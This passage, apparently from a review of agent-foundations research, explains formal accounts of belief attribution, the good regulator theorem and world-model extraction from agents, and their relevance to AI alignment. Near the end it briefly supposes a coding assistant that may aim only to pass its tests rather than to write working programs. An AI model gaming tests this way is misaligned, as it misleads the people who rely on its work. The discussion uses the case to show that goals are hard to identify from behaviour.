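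The FEP also has advantages over interpretation maps. It covers approximate inference, while interpretation maps so far require exact updating, and it is meant to single out one belief for each state, where interpretation maps allow many. Virgo and colleagues thought a consistency equation for approximate inference should exist, perhaps based on free energy, but they did not have one. The precise relation between the two theories is unknown, and in 2025 Virgo and colleagues still could not say whether their newer results connect exactly with the FEP.

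### Interpreting behaviour alone

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) instead starts from a system's policy, which gives the probability of each action after every possible history of inputs and actions. The observer does not need to know the system's internal mechanism, but must know how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs, including those it will never receive, and no finite number of tests can show that.

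The observer then imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions with sensor values. At each step the environment also produces a signal of success or failure, which the system cannot see. A policy is optimal for this environment if no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. If the system's policy is optimal, the observer may say that the system believes it is in this environment and wants to succeed there. McGregor and colleagues call this attribution a normative-epistemic state, because it combines a goal with a belief.

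Goals and beliefs are hard to separate. Suppose that a system's goal is to succeed at least once. Its first step succeeds 90% of the time and leads to situation X. Otherwise it fails and leads to situation Y. The system cannot tell X from Y, and its next step can succeed only through action A in X and only through action B in Y. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being in X is 0.9. But in X the system has already achieved its goal, so choosing A leaves its overall chance of success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1 if B always works in Y. An optimal system therefore chooses B, as if it were certain of being in Y.

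The observer can describe such a system by updating the attributed belief on the sensor value and on the assumption that success has not happened yet, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy that is optimal for one environment remains optimal for the environment updated in this way. They also prove that the observer can return to ordinary Bayesian updating by attributing a slightly different environment, where nothing counts after the first success. In the example, the system would then believe it is probably in X but choose B because A can no longer gain it anything. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so the observer cannot tell from the behaviour whether the system thinks it is probably in X or certainly in Y.

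The second paper also proves that for every deterministic policy there is an environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. The proof uses an environment that offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as the system follows the policy exactly. After a single departure, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy will eventually succeed with probability 1, whereas one that departs from it at the first step has a 1/4 chance of never succeeding. A policy that involves chance is never the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of other policies, at least one of which must perform at least as well.

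This result undermines any test that identifies agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal, since all deterministic behaviour passes. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it is ever useful to say that a system believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. They also admit that their framework cannot rank attributions, so it does not capture Dennett's idea that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others.

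### Agents with limited minds

Real agents have limited memory and computing power, so their policies are rarely the best possible. McGregor and colleagues allow for this by comparing a system only with others that share its limits. In a puzzle they adapt, an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits needs to take the second one. The driver has no memory, and so can only choose a probability p of leaving and apply it at every exit. The chance of success is (1 − p) × p, which is highest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2. A driver who could remember one exit would always succeed, but among drivers without memory, the random policy of tossing a coin at each exit is uniquely optimal.

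Under this restriction, the attributed state may no longer update as it should. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated task is to take the next one, and a p close to 1 would be far better than 1/2, but the driver still tosses a coin. McGregor and colleagues show that value-laden filtering does work within any class of policies where a member could switch to another member's behaviour after one particular history and still belong to the class. Limits on memory usually break this condition, since the system would have to remember the history to switch.

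This answers part of the objection that real systems are not exactly optimal. A forager with a poor memory can still be the best possible forager with that memory. But the observer also chooses the class of competitors, and if that class contains only the system's own policy, the system is optimal for every environment. The observer therefore needs evidence from outside the theory to justify the class, such as a measured limit on how much an animal can remember. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits will help show which attributions are worth making, but they say they have only begun to address the question.

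## Must a system that achieves its goal have a model of the world, and why does this matter for alignment?

Observers can choose to interpret many systems as having beliefs. An older and stronger claim is that no system can reliably achieve a goal without a model of its surroundings. If so, any AI system that is good at achieving its goals contains a model of the world that researchers might be able to find and inspect. The claim comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and the network's 2025 theorem is a new version of it.

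### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that successful regulation requires a model. They thought this gave brain science a theoretical foundation, since a brain that keeps its owner alive is a regulator and so must model its environment.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. For example, when a hunter shoots at a pheasant, the system includes the bird and the gun, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is, is as low as possible.

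Suppose that in some state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the one that is already more common overall. So all the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of those actions and drop the rest without changing any outcome. The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

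The proof covers only this simplified regulator. If two actions work equally well in some state, a regulator that chooses between them at random is just as successful, but its action is not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators exist and dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. As Virgo and colleagues point out, the mathematician John Baez and the alignment researcher John Wentworth had already noted in blog posts that the theorem proves less than its title claims.

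The theorem also uses a weak definition of a model. The proof allows the regulator's action to depend directly on the system's state, so the regulator does not need to infer that state from evidence. A regulator that does the same thing in every state can also count as a model, because a constant function is still a function. Low entropy does not mean success in the everyday sense either, since a broken heater that holds a room at exactly 45 °C produces a perfectly predictable outcome.

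Wentworth repaired the theorem in 2021 by having the regulator learn about the world first and find out its task later. Suppose someone hears a weather forecast in the morning and can remember only a summary of it. Remembering "yes" or "no" is enough if they will only have to decide whether to take an umbrella, but if a friend may later offer a bet on rain at any odds, they need to remember the exact probability. More generally, if the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs call for different choices in at least one of them, the smallest memory that allows optimal choices contains exactly the Bayesian posterior. This is a much better notion of a model, but the result assumes optimal choices and no wasted memory, and a trained neural network may not meet either assumption. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post from an agent foundations fellowship,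 keeps the original aim of low entropy and extends the theorem to regulators with imperfect knowledge.

Control theory has a related result, the internal model principle. In the version Baltieri and colleagues examined, a controller steers a machine, called the plant, against disturbances from an environment it cannot influence. If the controller always succeeds eventually, and from then on no longer needs to react to the plant, its state must change in step with the whole system, much as a tide clock follows the tides without measuring them. To conclude that the controller models the environment in particular, control theorists also assume that the environment's state determines the state of everything else, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate. They proved that an internal model of this kind can also be interpreted as a set of beliefs that update consistently, but these beliefs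 change on a fixed schedule, whatever the controller observes. The set-up also requires the controller to observe the plant's full state, which animals and robots can rarely do.

### The 2025 theorem

Virgo and colleagues dropped these assumptions in 2025. In their set-up, an agent acts, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's internal state changes in response. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable, and these form the good set. The good set can concern the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or the agent itself, such as an animal's body temperature. A regulating set is a non-empty collection of combinations within the good set that the system never leaves once inside. If a regulating set exists, the agent is a good regulator, even if it can't recover from a bad start.

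Take an invented thermostat in a room whose temperature can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The good set contains every combination in which the temperature is 2 or 3. Heating adds 1 and being off subtracts 1, within the room's limits. A reading of 3 or more switches the thermostat off, and a lower reading switches it to heating. There are four acceptable starting points:

| Thermostat | Temperature | Next temperature | Next thermostat state | Still acceptable? |
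|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | 2 | 3 | off | yes |
| off | 3 | 2 | heat | yes |
| heat | 3 | 4 | off | no |
| off | 2 | 1 | heat | no |

Each of the first two combinations leads to the other, so together they form a regulating set. It is the only one, because the other two combinations lead immediately out of the good set.

The observer finds the thermostat's beliefs by looking at which temperatures the regulating set pairs with each of the thermostat's states. It pairs heating with 2 and off with 3, so the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 2 when heating and 3 when off. These beliefs update correctly. If the temperature is 2 and the thermostat is heating, the next temperature must be 3, and the thermostat switches to off, the state paired with 3.

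The general proof works in the same way. For a regulating set R, an agent state x and an environment state y, the belief is

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

This is the set of environment states that the agent considers possible, without any probabilities. If y is one of them, then (x, y) is in R, and because the system never leaves R, the next pair (x′, y′) is also in R. So y′ is among the states that the agent considers possible once it is in x′. This holds for every y the agent considered possible, so the new belief includes everything that the old belief, the action and the reading leave open. It may include more, since the definition allows an agent to forget information but not to become certain without grounds. Conversely, consistent beliefs define a set that the system never leaves. Because R lies inside the good set, the agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied.

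The proof is short because beliefs and regulating sets are two descriptions of the same thing. The thermostat contains only a switch, and the observer supplies the account of how heating changes the room. The thermostat's beliefs can be false, for example if it starts out heating at a temperature of 3. They also depend on what the observer thinks it is for, even though the thermostat itself stays the same. If all four temperatures are acceptable, the set of all combinations of states is a regulating set, and under that set the thermostat only ever believes that the temperature is between 1 and 4. The observer could still choose the smaller regulating set and recover the original beliefs.

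Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how trivial a model can be. A doorstop has one state, so it has one belief, which never changes, however complicated the events around it. They contrast it with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. They describe the detective, whose internal state changes with each discovery, as highly "intertwined" with the environment. The theorem covers both cases, so it is consistent with simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model. The theorem therefore doesn't support Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and their proof covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

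### Agent foundations

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Agent foundations is the part of the field that looks for mathematical accounts of agents, goals, beliefs and world models. In the 2023 talk, Baltieri connected it with the network's work and divided alignment problems into two groups. The first group concerns whether a system that is not an agent can become one over time, whether parts that are not agents can combine into one, and how agents develop goals of their own, all of which require a definition of agency. The second group starts with an agent already defined and concerns, for example, whether its goals can drift from those its designers gave it, or how it interacts with other agents. Baltieri linked the first group to the FEP and the second to active inference. He also suggested that AI systems achieve goals by modelling their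 environment, but cautioned against taking this for granted.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that the FEP is a good place to start. He objected that it follows from premises so weak, roughly that living things stay alive, that almost nothing interesting can come from it. Its defenders answer that it is a framework for building models, which researchers must then test one by one.

Alignment organisations have also supported the research directly. Simon McGregor and colleagues acknowledge financial and technical help with the papers on the intentional stance from Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), which funds AI safety research. They also acknowledge the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague for supporting McGregor. Another fellowship post, *The Internal Model Principle*, examines what the control theory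 result might reveal about the "agent-like structure problem", which is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be organised like one inside.

### Extracting a world model from behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reached a stronger conclusion than the good regulator theorem by assuming a more capable agent, one that can pursue many different goals on request, including long sequences of sub-goals. They proved that someone who knows only the agent's choices can work out how its actions change the world.

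Their method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed 70% of the time. A researcher tells it either to raise its left arm and then open the door at most 6 times in 10 attempts, or to raise its right arm and then open it more than 6 times. The second option has a 65% chance of success, so a perfect agent raises its right arm. If the researcher moves the dividing line from 6 to 7, the first option becomes the better one, with a 62% chance of success, and the agent raises its left arm. The researcher can infer from this switch that the door opens about 7 times in 10.

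The method works for imperfect agents too. Let P be the true probability that an action has a given result, and P̂ the researcher's estimate. If the agent can pursue goals with up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it meets this standard on long enough tasks. But Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract any useful model from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even if those choices are optimal.

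The doorstop's model is trivial because the doorstop achieves only one goal in one way, which is all the good regulator theorem requires. In Wentworth's theorem and that of Richens and colleagues, an agent must be prepared for many tasks, so it needs a substantial model.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent makes no random choices and sees the full state of a finite world with unchanging rules, where it can reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world or act partly at random, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. For random agents, the proof requires a success rate above half the best possible. Some such limit is unavoidable, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always achieve at least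 half the best possible rate, yet nothing could be learned from its choices.

The main limitation for alignment is that the researcher has to give the agent its goals. As Richens and colleagues explain, planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour and a model. Their method infers the model from behaviour and a goal. It could reveal what a capable assistant knows about the effects of its actions, but not what the assistant would pursue without instructions. The proof also doesn't show where the model is inside a neural network.

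### Telling agents from other systems

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test: an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewired a heating system so that switching it on cooled the room. A person would soon stop switching it on in winter, but a simple thermostat would keep doing so. The thermostat, considered apart from its designer, therefore fails the test. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for finding agents from data, including experimental results.

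The algorithm needs a causal model that separates ordinary variables from "mechanism" variables, which determine how the ordinary ones behave. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the theory does not settle which variables are mechanisms, and the algorithm can find an agent in one version of a model and none in an essentially identical version. Here too, the answer depends partly on the modeller's earlier choices. The algorithm also assumes that some variables represent what agents value, and it remains a theoretical procedure.

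*Agents and Devices*, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, tries to distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour and to infer the agents' goals. McGregor and colleagues observe that this approach assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. Because of their proof about deterministic policies, they doubt that behaviour alone can separate the two. A researcher could still use such a test by treating contrived goals, like the one in that proof, as unlikely, but the result would then depend partly on which goals the researcher considers plausible.

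### Could this theory reveal an AI system's goals?

The network's definitions could help researchers test claims about what an AI system believes. If someone says that a pattern of activity in a neural network encodes a belief, that belief should change correctly when new evidence arrives. If it doesn't, the claim fails, as some readings of the coin-counting machine did.

The theory also gives a reason not to assume that a system has one true goal. Suppose a coding assistant always produces programs that pass their tests. It may be trying to write programs that work, or only to pass the tests, and its behaviour will fit both descriptions until it is given a test that a faulty program can pass. More testing could separate these two goals, but McGregor and colleagues' results imply that even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour would leave several combinations of goals and beliefs that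 fit.

The good regulator theorem is little help in discovering an unknown goal, however, because the observer has to supply the goal in the form of the good set. Trying every possible good set wouldn't single out one goal, because even the four-temperature thermostat is a good regulator for several of them. Virgo and colleagues suggest scoring the observer's choices numerically or studying all of them together, but have not yet done either.

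One remaining obstacle is that the definitions developed in this research require beliefs to update exactly, while a trained neural network may do so only roughly. The other is scale. The worked examples are coin counters, small decision problems and a forgetful driver, and applying the same definitions to a large language model would first require finding a suitable description of its internal states.

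*Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026) has a similar gap. In it, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston and Daniel Polani, propose a way to measure how much agency a system has, whether or not its designers used active inference. Their example is a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, which can go left, go right or look for a cue, and may find cheese or receive a shock. They changed the agent's internal model to produce versions with zero, intermediate and high agency, as measured by "empowerment", the degree to which an agent's actions can influence what it expects to observe. They could read off the agent's beliefs and preferences because they had written them into it, which nobody does in that form for a language model.
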